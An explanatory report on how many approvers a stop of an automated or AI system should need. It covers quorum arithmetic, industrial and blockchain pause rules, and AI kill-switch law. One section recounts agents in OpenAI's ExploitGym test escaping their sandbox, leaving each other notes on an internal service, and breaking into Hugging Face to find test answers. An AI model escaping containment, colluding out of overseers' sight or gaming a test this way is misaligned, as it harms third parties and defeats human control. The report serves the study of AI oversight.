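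In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) thought the conditions favouring polyarchies were the more plausible ones. But they were writing about economic projects in general, so this only weakly supports letting one person stop an AI system.

Their work also shows that a hierarchy can be slower than a committee, because a committee's members all judge at the same time while each level of a hierarchy waits for the level below. If the refund company sent its request up a chain of three managers who each took ten minutes, the stop would take 30 minutes instead of 7.8.

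Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, worked out how to calculate the best k directly. Let q₁ be the chance that a holder misses an emergency and q₂ the chance that a holder wrongly approves a stop. Let β be the cost of a wrongful stop divided by the cost of a missed emergency, multiplied by how many occasions for a wrongful stop there are for each emergency. Then the best k is

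[ln β − n ln r] / ln(t/r), rounded up, where t = (1 − q₁)/q₂ and r = q₁/(1 − q₂).

For the refund company, q₁ = 0.2 and q₂ = 0.01. If β = 1, so that the two errors matter equally overall, the formula gives 1.34, which rounds up to two approvals. Two-of-five is best for β between about 0.13 and 53, which is a very wide range. Below it, one approval is best, and above it, at least three are needed. The formula leaves out delay, which is a reason to require fewer approvals.

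### The break-even point

To account for delay, suppose the company has 0.1 emergencies a year, or one every ten years. Suppose too, for now, that every holder recognises every emergency, so delay is the quorum's only drawback.

Three-of-five adds 7.83 − 2.00 = 5.83 minutes to each emergency, or 0.583 minutes of extra harm in an average year. One-person stopping adds 0.0490 wrongful stops a year. One-person stopping is therefore cheaper if

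0.0490 × (cost of a wrongful stop) < 0.583 × (harm per minute),

that is, if a wrongful stop costs less than about 12 minutes of unstopped harm. If the faulty system pays out $1,000 a minute, a wrongful stop has to cost less than about $12,000.

The company could also choose two-of-five approval. Compared with letting one person order a stop, this adds 2.5 minutes to each emergency and prevents almost all wrongful stops, so it is better if a wrongful stop does more harm than about five minutes of an emergency. Requiring a third approval is better still only if a wrongful stop does more harm than about 340 minutes of an emergency. On these inputs, three-of-five beats one-person stopping above 12 minutes, but two-of-five is the best of the three between about five and 340 minutes.

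The break-even point rises in proportion to how often emergencies happen. It would be about two hours of harm with one emergency a year, and little more than a minute with one a century. A company that has never had an emergency can only guess at the frequency, so it can't know its break-even point precisely.

*RESCUE* (2026) reports a related calculation with measured inputs, for robots under the control of AI models. A monitor raised an alarm when a robot seemed to have stopped making progress. With one model, the monitor caught 88% of failures, but stopping and resetting the robot on every alarm would have been worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate were below about 1%. The actual rate was 7.25%. With a second model, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. Even a good detector can do more harm than good if it stops too many tasks that were going well. However, the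 calculation is based on time lost on robot tasks, and many more false alarms would be justified for a system that can do serious damage.

### Changing the assumptions

A smaller company might have only three holders. Letting any one of them stop the system, instead of requiring two, saves five minutes per emergency and adds about 0.03 wrongful stops a year. The break-even point is then 17 minutes of harm.

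Limiting one-person stopping to a single named person would be a mistake. That person would take ten minutes to answer on average, compared with 7.8 minutes for three out of five people to answer. One-person stopping is fast in this model because any of several people can do it. A single named person would be faster than the quorum only if they were on duty and watching the system.

Adding holders helps a quorum too. Three-of-ten takes 3.4 minutes, stops 99.99% of emergencies and causes a wrongful stop in about 0.01% of years. It is faster than three-of-five and misses fewer emergencies, while still allowing far fewer wrongful stops than one-of-five. The company has to train ten people and protect ten credentials. Sah and Stiglitz use this kind of cost to explain why organisations don't keep adding evaluators until they stop making mistakes.

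Missed emergencies affect the comparison more than delay does. Suppose again that each holder recognises an emergency with probability 0.8, and that the faulty system runs for ten hours if the holders don't stop it. Holders who don't recognise the emergency never approve, so the quorum takes longer to form or never forms. The average emergency then runs about 43 minutes longer under three-of-five than under one-person stopping, and three-of-five is better only if a wrongful stop does more than 87 minutes of harm, up from 12. Two-of-five misses few emergencies and is still better than one-person stopping if a wrongful stop does more than about 16 minutes of harm.

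The company can also reduce the cost of a wrongful stop by limiting how long one person's stop lasts. Suppose the company loses $50 a minute while the refund system is down. A wrongful stop that lasts five hours costs $15,000, which is above the original $12,000 threshold. If the stop expires after an hour unless a quorum extends it, the cost falls to $3,000 and one-person stopping is the cheapest of the three rules. This holds only if the same person can't keep renewing the stop.

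### When the holders are not independent

The 0.001% figure for three-of-five is the least reliable number in the model because it is the product of three small probabilities. It is too high in one respect, since it counts three wrongful approvals in the same year even if they are months apart. More importantly, it treats the approvals as independent, when in practice one person makes a request and the others respond to it.

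If one holder asks for a wrongful stop and each of the other four has a 10% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least two agree is about 5%. The yearly risk of a wrongful stop is then 0.26%, about 260 times the figure for holders who act independently. If each has a 50% chance of agreeing, because the person asking is their manager or because they never read requests carefully, the yearly risk is 3.4%. The quorum then prevents less than a third of wrongful stops, and the break-even point rises to 38 minutes of harm. Holders who have agreed in advance to misuse their power provide no protection from one another.

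Honest holders can still approve a harmful action if they all see the same false evidence. In early 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose wallet needed approval from at least three people. According to NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, the thieves altered the web interface that the approvers used. The approvers thought they were reviewing a routine internal transfer, but they were handing over control of the wallet. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) notes that all the approvers relied on that interface. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said the approvers didn't check the full transaction details on their hardware devices. A fake emergency on a shared dashboard could similarly lead holders to approve a wrongful stop.

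In the model, a quorum is less valuable when the holders rely on the same evidence. Suppose each holder still has a 1% yearly risk, but half of it comes from something that would fool all five at once. A one-person rule then leads to a wrongful stop in 3.0% of years and a three-of-five rule in 0.5%, and the break-even point doubles to about 24 minutes. If all of the risk is shared, both rules lead to a wrongful stop in 1% of years, and the quorum only adds delay.

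Adding more approvers does not solve this. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) count how many separate faults it would take to mislead enough approvers. If one out-of-date data feed reaches three members of a three-of-five quorum, one fault is enough, and it remains enough however many approvers the organisation adds while still requiring only three approvals. In their simulation of a three-of-five quorum, a fault that reached all five reviewers always led to an unsafe approval, one that reached two did so in 12% of cases, and one that reached a single reviewer did so in 0.2%. He and Yu set the simulated reviewers' error rates themselves, so the results illustrate the arithmetic and don't show how real reviewers behave.

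The remedy is to give the holders different sources of information. At the refund company, one could look at the system's own dashboard, another at the bank's payment records and a third at customer complaints. In a simulated two-of-three quorum, separate evidence reduced unsafe approvals from 97% to 7%. Having three different AI models review the same evidence, instead of three copies of one model, made almost no difference, but that comparison left out faults that the copies might share.

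That omission matters if a company uses AI systems as approvers. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) reports 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. When the same model voted several times, its errors were almost perfectly correlated, so a committee of three copies was hardly better than one. Open-weight models from different families still had an average correlation of about 0.6. In the paper's mathematical model, every k-of-n rule behaves like a single judge as the correlation approaches 1.

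Li and Hai also tried choosing k according to how harmful each of the two errors is, instead of using majority voting. This reduced the overall loss by about 16%, and more than four-fifths of that improvement didn't require modelling the correlations. So a company that can't measure how its approvers' errors are related can still benefit from choosing k this way, at least on tasks like these.

If all five holders keep their credentials in one password manager with a 1% yearly chance of a break-in, the yearly risk that a thief could meet a three-of-five quorum rises from 0.001% to about 1%. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), written by employees of a security company, recommends counting "trust domains", the parts of a system that share an administrator, an owner of the keys or a way of being compromised. Five approvers whose passwords one administrator can reset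 are, in effect, in a single domain. The count is reliable only if the analyst includes every route an attacker could take, such as software updates and account recovery.

Dependence can also cause the holders to miss a real emergency. If a broken dashboard hides one emergency in five from everybody, one-person stopping does no better than three-of-five, and both stop only 80% of emergencies. Even people who see the danger may not act. *The Law of Stop* (2026) gives the example of a pilot who continues an unstable approach to the runway when the rules call for going around. The 99.97% figure for one-person stopping holds only if whoever recognises the emergency gives the order, but with five people entitled to do so, each may wait for somebody else.

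## Why do safety rules treat stopping differently from other powerful actions?

Many written safety rules, unlike the model of the refund company, treat a stop differently from other actions that need approval. They require a second person before a dangerous command but loosen that requirement in an emergency, and some let anyone within reach stop a machine but make it harder to restart.

### How NIST reworded its exception

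NIST's catalogue of safeguards, SP 800-53, has an optional rule requiring two people to approve powerful commands. The explanatory text in Revision 4 (2013), reproduced by the security company Tenable, said organisations "do not require dual authorization mechanisms when immediate responses are necessary" for public and environmental safety. Revision 5 (2020) instead tells organisations to "consider the risk associated with implementing dual authorization mechanisms" in the same situation.

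NIST added the new sentence after the first draft of Revision 5. It does not appear in *Markup Version of Special Publication 800-53 Revison 5, Initial Public Draft*, which marks that draft's changes from Revision 4. NIST also did not apply the sentence everywhere. The catalogue has a separate rule on dual authorization for moving or deleting audit records, and the older text of that rule, also reproduced by Tenable, had no emergency exception. Revision 5 added one in the old, unqualified wording. The current catalogue therefore makes a firmer exception for deleting logs, which is seldom urgent, than for powerful commands in general. This looks more like uneven editing than a change of policy.

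Under a US defence security rule on STIG Viewer (2011), applications should not use dual authorization when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response, because getting a second approval may take time.

An organisation that required two people for an emergency shutdown went against NIST's guidance under the old wording, but under the new wording it can keep the second approver if it has considered the delay. Neither version specifies who decides that a response must be immediate, or how fast a second approval must be for the delay not to matter. Both concern public and environmental safety, so they don't cover a refund system that is only losing money. Within that scope, they cover any urgent command, and opening a relief valve or starting a pump can be as urgent as a shutdown.

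NIST's safeguard on emergency power switches for computer equipment comes closer to a rule about stopping. It calls on organisations to put the switches where authorised staff can reach them easily and to protect them against unauthorised use, but it doesn't require a second person.

### Control rooms and red buttons

IEC 62443 is a family of security standards for industrial control systems, the computers that run facilities such as chemical plants and power stations. One part requires these systems to support dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the industrial process, though only at the highest of four security levels. An accompanying note gives the example of changing a critical process's set point, the target (such as a temperature) that the system tries to maintain. The note advises against dual approval when an immediate response is needed to protect health, safety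 or the environment, as in an emergency shutdown.

A chemical reactor illustrates NIST's standard. Setting its target temperature far too high could cause an explosion, and a legitimate change to the target can usually wait for a colleague's approval, but shutting down a runaway reaction can't wait.

IEC 62443 applies the same reasoning to identity checks. Operators normally have to identify themselves, but the check must not hinder emergency actions. Many computers lock users out after several wrong passwords, but the standard suggests exempting operator workstations in case someone mistypes a password during an emergency. It also lets plants rely on physical security, such as a locked control-room door, for part of the protection a login would provide.

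From the third security level up, the system must also let a supervisor override an operator's normal permissions for a set time or sequence of events. This is a break-glass procedure that keeps a second person involved. A supervisor could use it for actions other than stopping, such as letting an operator start a standby pump.

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, defines an emergency stop as a function triggered by a single human action. The function must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions. The red stop button has no login, so a visitor who sees someone's sleeve caught in a conveyor can press it.

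The button then stays in until someone releases it by hand. Releasing it must only permit a restart, which takes a separate command. Without this rule, someone who twisted the button back to see whether it was stuck could start the conveyor while the colleague's arm was still in it. The separate command gives people time to check that everyone is clear.

The standard allows the worker who pressed the stop button to release it, look around and press start. Restarting takes more deliberate steps than stopping but doesn't require a second person, so a factory that wants a supervisor to approve restarts has to add that rule itself.

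### Compound's pause guardian

Some blockchain software has a similar asymmetry, which anyone can check in the code. Compound is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency. Holders of its COMP token vote on changes. According to Compound, a proposal goes through two days of review, three days of voting and a two-day wait, so any change takes at least a week.

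The final wait protects users, who can take their money out before a change they dislike takes effect. But it also prevents honest administrators from acting quickly when somebody finds a serious bug. OpenZeppelin (2019), a security firm that audited the code, explained that Compound created the "pause guardian" to solve this problem. The guardian can immediately stop people from depositing, borrowing, transferring their deposits or liquidating loans (seizing the collateral of a borrower whose loan is no longer safely covered). It can't stop anyone from repaying a loan or withdrawing a deposit.

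In the version OpenZeppelin first examined, the guardian could both pause and resume these functions. Compound removed the guardian's power to resume them before the audit report came out, so only the main administrator could do so, after the usual delay. OpenZeppelin also found that a malicious guardian could block its own replacement by nominating a different successor before the new guardian accepted the role. Compound changed the code so that only the administrator can appoint the guardian.

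The newer version, Compound III, doesn't have the same asymmetry. According to Compound's *Governance*, the guardian can also pause withdrawals. In a copy of the code on Etherscan, a site for inspecting Ethereum, one function sets five on/off switches, and both the guardian and the voters' governing contract can call it. The guardian can therefore unpause as well as pause. Each call overwrites all five switches, so if the guardian has paused withdrawals and then hurriedly pauses transfers without repeating the first instruction, withdrawals resume by accident.

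The pause is wider in Compound III because users borrow by withdrawing more than they have deposited, so the guardian can't block new loans without also blocking withdrawals.

In November 2025, a token that Compound accepted as collateral was trading at $0.86 while Compound's price feed still valued it at $1.06, so people could borrow more than their collateral was worth. According to The Defiant's *Compound Resumes Withdrawals from USDC, USDS Markets*, Compound paused withdrawals and new loans in three markets on the advice of Gauntlet, its risk manager, and reopened two of them the next day. The Defiant doesn't report who lifted the pause, but the guardian probably did, since an ordinary vote takes a week.

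The related token deUSD later fell below three cents, so the pause probably prevented some bad loans. But it also kept depositors from withdrawing their money, including people who had never touched the failing tokens. Under the older design, they could have withdrawn throughout, but anything the guardian paused by mistake would have taken a week to resume.

The guardian is a group in both versions. Compound's "Community Multi-Sig" holds the role. A multi-sig is an account that normally acts only when enough of its holders sign (a k-of-n quorum). *Renewing the Community Multisig* (cylon and PGov, 2025), a proposal to renew the group's funding, listed seven paid signers and two security firms and described quarterly fire drills, but didn't state how many signatures a pause needs. Token holders voted the proposal down. Gauntlet's *Guide to protocol risk controls* reports that services built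 on Compound's older voting software also usually give the guardian role to a multi-sig and leave resuming to a vote.

Compound's code lets a small group skip a week-long public vote, but one person still can't act without a quorum.

### Lido's four signatures to go and one to stop

Lido, another service on Ethereum, does have a stop that one person can use. It pools its customers' ether, Ethereum's currency, and deposits it with operators who help run the network for a reward. The designers found that a dishonest operator could steal a deposit by making a small one first, so Lido appointed six guardians to check for such tricks. Lido's *DepositSecurityModule* requires four of the six to sign before any deposit goes ahead.

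Four guardians could still conspire with an operator, so any single guardian can halt deposits, and only the contract's owner can resume them. Under an ordinary 4-of-6 rule, the other five could go ahead even if one honest guardian refused to sign, but here that guardian can stop them.

The single guardian needs time to act, so Lido also limits the pace of deposits. Its documentation gives the example of at most 150 deposits followed by a gap of 25 blocks, about five minutes on Ethereum. At the standard 32 ether per deposit, conspirators could take at most 4,800 ether before an honest guardian had a chance to respond. Each guardian runs a program that checks for dishonest deposits and, according to Lido, automatically broadcasts a signed pause message when it finds one. The message expires after a set number of blocks, so nobody can save it and use it later.

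Lido is more cautious about pausing customers' withdrawals. Its pause powers differ in how many people must agree and how long the effect lasts:

| What the holders can do | Signatures needed | When the pause ends |
|---|---|---|
| Halt new deposits | 1 of 6 | When the contract's owner resumes them |
| Pause withdrawals with a "GateSeal" | 3 of 6 | By itself, after 11 days |
| Extend a GateSeal pause | 5 of 6 | When token holders vote to end it |

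According to Lido's *Emergency Brakes*, the GateSeal works once and expires if nobody uses it. Lido says it requires three signatures to prevent any one party from controlling the tool. The same six people can extend a pause, but only while customers are formally objecting to a governance decision, which can delay the votes Lido would otherwise rely on. Extending a pause takes more signatures because the effect lasts longer and the decision is less urgent, according to *LIP-28*, a description of Lido's governance rules.

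This is a sensible way to set a quorum, and it resembles the refund company's one-hour stop, which only a quorum could extend. *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle*, a proposal to keep the GateSeal for another year, made much the same case. If the committee paused withdrawals when nothing was wrong, the only direct effect would be that customers could not withdraw for a limited time.

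In 2026 Lido deployed a replacement for the GateSeal. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* explains that a committee can still pause each contract only once, and token holders must then vote to restore the committee's power before it can do so again. The committee can't choose the length of the pause or end it. At least once a year, it must send a "heartbeat", a test transaction that proves it is still reachable, or it loses the power to pause. AWS's test votes for approvers address the same problem, but without this penalty.

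The new pause initially lasts 21 days. *CircuitBreaker*, the proposal on Lido's forum, bases this on the slowest likely response: two five-day votes (the second in case too few people vote in the first), a mandatory four-day delay, and a week to work out what to do. Allowing for this slow response means that a wrongful pause can last almost twice as long as before.

When the pause expires, withdrawals resume even if nobody has fixed the fault. A factory emergency stop must never let a machine restart automatically like this. The difference is reasonable because a conveyor that stays off usually harms nobody, while frozen withdrawals harm customers more every day. But an automatic restart is safe only if someone is sure to extend the pause when the danger remains. Under the older arrangement, the pause could be extended only by five signatures or a vote.

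### When stopping is the dangerous choice

All these rules assume that a stopped system does less harm than one running out of control. This is often true, but switching off a hospital ventilator can, within minutes, kill a patient who can't breathe without it. A stop button that any visitor could press would be a hazard. Hospitals want an alarm that brings staff quickly and a backup way to keep the patient breathing. The infusion pumps that Tasali and colleagues studied pose the same problem.

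Other systems are safe to stop only in part. The fuel in a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends, so operators have to keep the cooling pumps running after a shutdown. A crane that holds steel plates with an electromagnet would drop them if its emergency stop cut all power. ISO 13850 allows for some of this by permitting two kinds of stop, one that cuts power immediately and one that first brings the machine to a controlled halt. The designer has to choose between them in advance because the person pressing the button has no time to decide.

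Compound's older design is a good financial example of a partial stop. It blocked new loans and deposits, where a bug could cause more losses, but still let people withdraw their money, as they would need to in a crisis.

Restarting may also be expensive. When an aluminium smelter loses power for several hours, the metal can solidify in its cells, and repairs may take months. Facebook's engineers worried in 2021 that a sudden return of power demand could damage their equipment. The break-even calculation counts these as costs of a wrongful stop, and they may be far larger than the cost of the downtime. A time limit doesn't reduce them much, because most of the damage comes from stopping at all.

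A stop can also benefit whoever orders it. OpenZeppelin warned that a dishonest guardian could make risky bets on Compound with borrowed money, then pause liquidation to save their own collateral if the market turned against them. Such a pause takes money from other people, and a later decision to resume may come too late to recover it. The auditors suggested weighing this risk against the damage from bugs that a pause might limit. Compound kept the power in a slightly different form.

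Software developers disagree about how much weight to give such abuse. In *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, a discussion on OpenZeppelin's forum, one developer's teammate proposed letting any one holder pause a contract. The developer preferred to require two signatures and keep two signers always on call, because a pause is "not a harmless action" and an attacker could time one to hurt a particular party. The developer had asked the wider community and was surprised to find more support for a single signature, on the grounds that a few seconds' delay can be disastrous.

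Another participant suggested letting anyone on a list pause but requiring two people to resume, so that honest members could undo a rogue member's pause. This works if a short pause does little harm. It also needs a limit on repeated pauses, as at the refund company. Base's *Pause activity*, a guide for people who issue tokens on another blockchain, describes separate roles for pausing and resuming, so an issuer can let more people pause than resume.

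### How often people misuse a stop

A stop control that anyone can use invites false alarms, as Boston found with its street fire-alarm boxes. A factory stop button is less likely to have this problem because the people near it are mostly employees, and colleagues will notice who pressed it. Designers can also put a collar around the button so that nobody presses it by leaning on it.

Passenger trains are in between. Any passenger can pull the emergency handle, which is usually next to a notice about the penalty for improper use. On many newer trains the handle alerts the driver, who can delay the braking if the train is in a tunnel or on a bridge, where a fire would be harder to escape. The driver is a second person who can overrule the stop, but the train brakes unless the driver steps in. This protects against pranks and well-meant stops in the wrong place, and adds only a few seconds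 of delay. It depends on a driver always being at the controls.

The record for software is short. According to Lido's forum proposal, nobody triggered a GateSeal in its first three years, so there were no wrongful pauses. That is mildly reassuring, but if pauses happened at random about once a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in three years. The GateSeal also needed three signatures from a published list of six people, so we can't infer from its record how often one person acting alone would have paused withdrawals by mistake, or what a thief with one stolen key would have done. The one-signature stop on deposits would be a better test, but Lido's documentation doesn't report how often guardians have used it.

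## Who can stop an AI system today, and how many people must agree?

People have seldom had to stop an advanced AI system in an emergency, but two cases from the summer of 2026 are well documented. In June, a letter from the US Commerce Secretary led Anthropic to switch off two of its Claude models for every customer worldwide. About two weeks later, staff at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, found AI agents misusing the company's internal network during a test and decided not to stop it. The agents then broke into another company.

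### The test that OpenAI let continue

ExploitGym tests whether AI agents can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep the agents off the internet. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service on OpenAI's own network. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI said that agents in training had started using Artifactory in May to leave one another notes, and then to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time.

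On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.

A week later, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it. Staff found signs that someone had gained administrator control of the service, so they took it offline on 5 July, fixed the flaws they knew about and rebuilt it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

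OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that anyone was waiting for a second approval. The responders had traced the alert to the right test but misjudged how serious it was. In the refund company's terms, they missed a real emergency. Requiring more approvals would only have made a stop less likely.

OpenAI also says that the leaders who handled the crash in July didn't know about the message board, although responders had seen it eight days earlier. So the tests resumed before those leaders understood that agents in separate runs were working together. Stopping the run in June might have given staff time to find this out, but it would have achieved little if they had restarted the test without learning anything new.

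After OpenAI decided to stop, the shutdown took days. Staff began ending the ExploitGym runs soon after a new alert on 19 July. By 23 July, they reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind most of the intrusion. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version that was still running. A company can stop an AI model completely only if it knows where every copy is running. OpenAI is now building tools that find and halt tests by the type of agent, task or workload.

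### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed how it handles uncertain cases. Software now monitors agents' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several stages of monitoring. Simple detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem.

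The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Previously, a test continued unless somebody decided to stop it.

The 30-minute rule would probably have changed the decision on 27 June if it had applied, because the responders had confirmed that the agents' activity was real. But OpenAI describes the rule only for its new monitoring system, and that alert came from a network-security tool. Staff would also have had to class the alert as severe.

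Even if everyone meets the targets, up to an hour can pass between detection and a pause, which may be too long. OpenAI's timeline shows agents uploading a malicious file to Hugging Face at 4:35 a.m. on 11 July. By 5:04, they had posted working credentials for Hugging Face's production systems on their message board. The delay matters less if the first warning comes early, and OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI tested this after improving the monitoring to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident.

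It is unclear how many people must agree to a stop. OpenAI's technical report gives paged responders "the option to end the relevant experiments", but doesn't specify whether one of them can do this alone. It also doesn't explain what happens if the security team thinks an alarm is false and the safety team disagrees, though its use of the word "conclusively" suggests that they should pause. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

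The rule also depends on somebody responding when paged. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds within a short time, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. It told two members of Congress the same, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

An automatic shutdown needs no approvals, so its value depends heavily on how often the monitor is wrong. The robot monitor in *RESCUE* caught most failures but raised too many false alarms for an automatic reset to be worthwhile. OpenAI can probably tolerate more false alarms in an internal test, where a wrongful stop mostly wastes research time, than in a product, where it could cut off millions of customers. For this reason, OpenAI's plan to use graded responses, with full shutdown only for the worst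 cases, makes sense.

OpenAI gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access for an independent investigation of the incident, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped check its main findings. Greg Casar, a House Democrat, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for the logs of recent incidents. Neither company released them, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

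### Stalling an action and cutting off an agent

A company can also stop a single action instead of a whole system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic's monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, stall a risky action and alert a person. A false alarm does little harm because it delays only that action.

The harder problem is noticing that something is wrong. However many people are allowed to use a stop control, none of them will use it unless they know there is a problem. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed to test it. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten.

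MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work. MuleSoft says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

Being able to choose what to stop is useful because wrongly stopping one session inconveniences one user, while wrongly stopping an account could halt much of a business. A customer could let any employee on duty stop a session and require two people to stop the account. But if an agent has already spread to other systems, stopping one session may not be enough, and the operator needs to be able to stop the account quickly.

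A more distant option, proposed in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, is AI chips that run only with valid authorization. Whoever issues the authorization could stop a system by withholding it, even if the company running the system refused to cooperate. A thief or a careless official could also stop many systems at once. The think tank acknowledges that existing versions of the technology would need strengthening against determined attempts to bypass them.

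### A government stop with one signature

The US government's order to Anthropic was meant to restrict foreigners' access to the company's models, not to shut them down. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

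The government had asked for a block on foreigners only, but Anthropic said it couldn't do that at such short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. A company with better controls over who was using its models might have been able to block fewer people.

According to press reports, the order followed a warning from a US company. Researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that gave access to powerful hacking abilities, such as finding unknown security flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic described the particular weaknesses as minor and common to other models. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time, so outsiders couldn't judge which side was right or tell how many officials had agreed before Lutnick signed.

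The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick signed a second letter that let selected organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, 18 days after it began. By then, a customer with employees in Canada had gone to court, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

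The legal argument was serious because the department had concluded in three opinions since 2009 that letting people use software over the internet, without giving them the software or its code, isn't an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it didn't already have that power. But Mayer Brown also thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for its concern about foreign military intelligence.

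A stop like this can do harm beyond the lost service. Senators warned in a letter (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026) that customers who expect sudden suspensions through a "black-box" process may switch to Chinese models. They noted that shares in one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the suspension. The share price is weak evidence that customers are leaving, since investors may have had other reasons to buy, but the concern is reasonable. Publishing at least a summary of the reasons for a stop would help customers judge how likely another is.

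### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a power designed to stop AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The details below come from a text dated ten days before the bill's introduction.

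The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider whether a stop might disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as milder steps such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version.

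The Secretary could order a stop after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

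Before making that determination, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but the Secretary alone could decide on a stop, even if both advisers objected. The bill sets no deadline for their advice, so a slow reply could delay a stop.

The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and tell users how the order might affect them. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The department would check that the company had complied and report to Congress on the incident and the reasons for the order.

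A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the stop would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and failing to decide would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. These rules favour stopping quickly, which is sensible in an emergency. But the official who gave the order would also be the first to review it, and a mistaken stop could do a lot of damage before a court ruled.

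The power might also come too late. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, while the agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days. The government could learn of an attack sooner from the victim or the press, as OpenAI did in July. Some covered incidents, such as a system hiding its actions, could occur before anyone is hurt, but the Secretary couldn't order a stop just because an incident seemed about to happen.

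Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered the break-in. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and that the model was unreleased. The exclusion is ambiguous, though, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. A government lawyer could argue that a test is no longer controlled once the agents are inside another company's servers. It would be better to settle this in the bill's text than during an emergency.

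### Europe's two-person rule and its stop button

The European Commission has had a comparable power since 2 August 2026. It can require a company to restrict a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, or to withdraw or recall it. The Commission normally decides by a majority of its 27 members, though it can delegate some decisions. The Next Web reports that nobody outside knows whether it has used the power, because the office responsible publishes nothing about it. The power also doesn't fit well with models that aren't on the market, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI used only internally.

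Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Under paragraph 4(e), the person overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. The paragraph doesn't require a second person's approval.

Paragraph 5 does require a second person, but for acting on a system's results rather than for stopping it. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each checked and confirmed it. Suppose a stadium uses cameras to look for banned fans. Two people must confirm a match before staff turn the visitor away, but the person overseeing the system can stop it alone if it starts flagging everyone in a red scarf.

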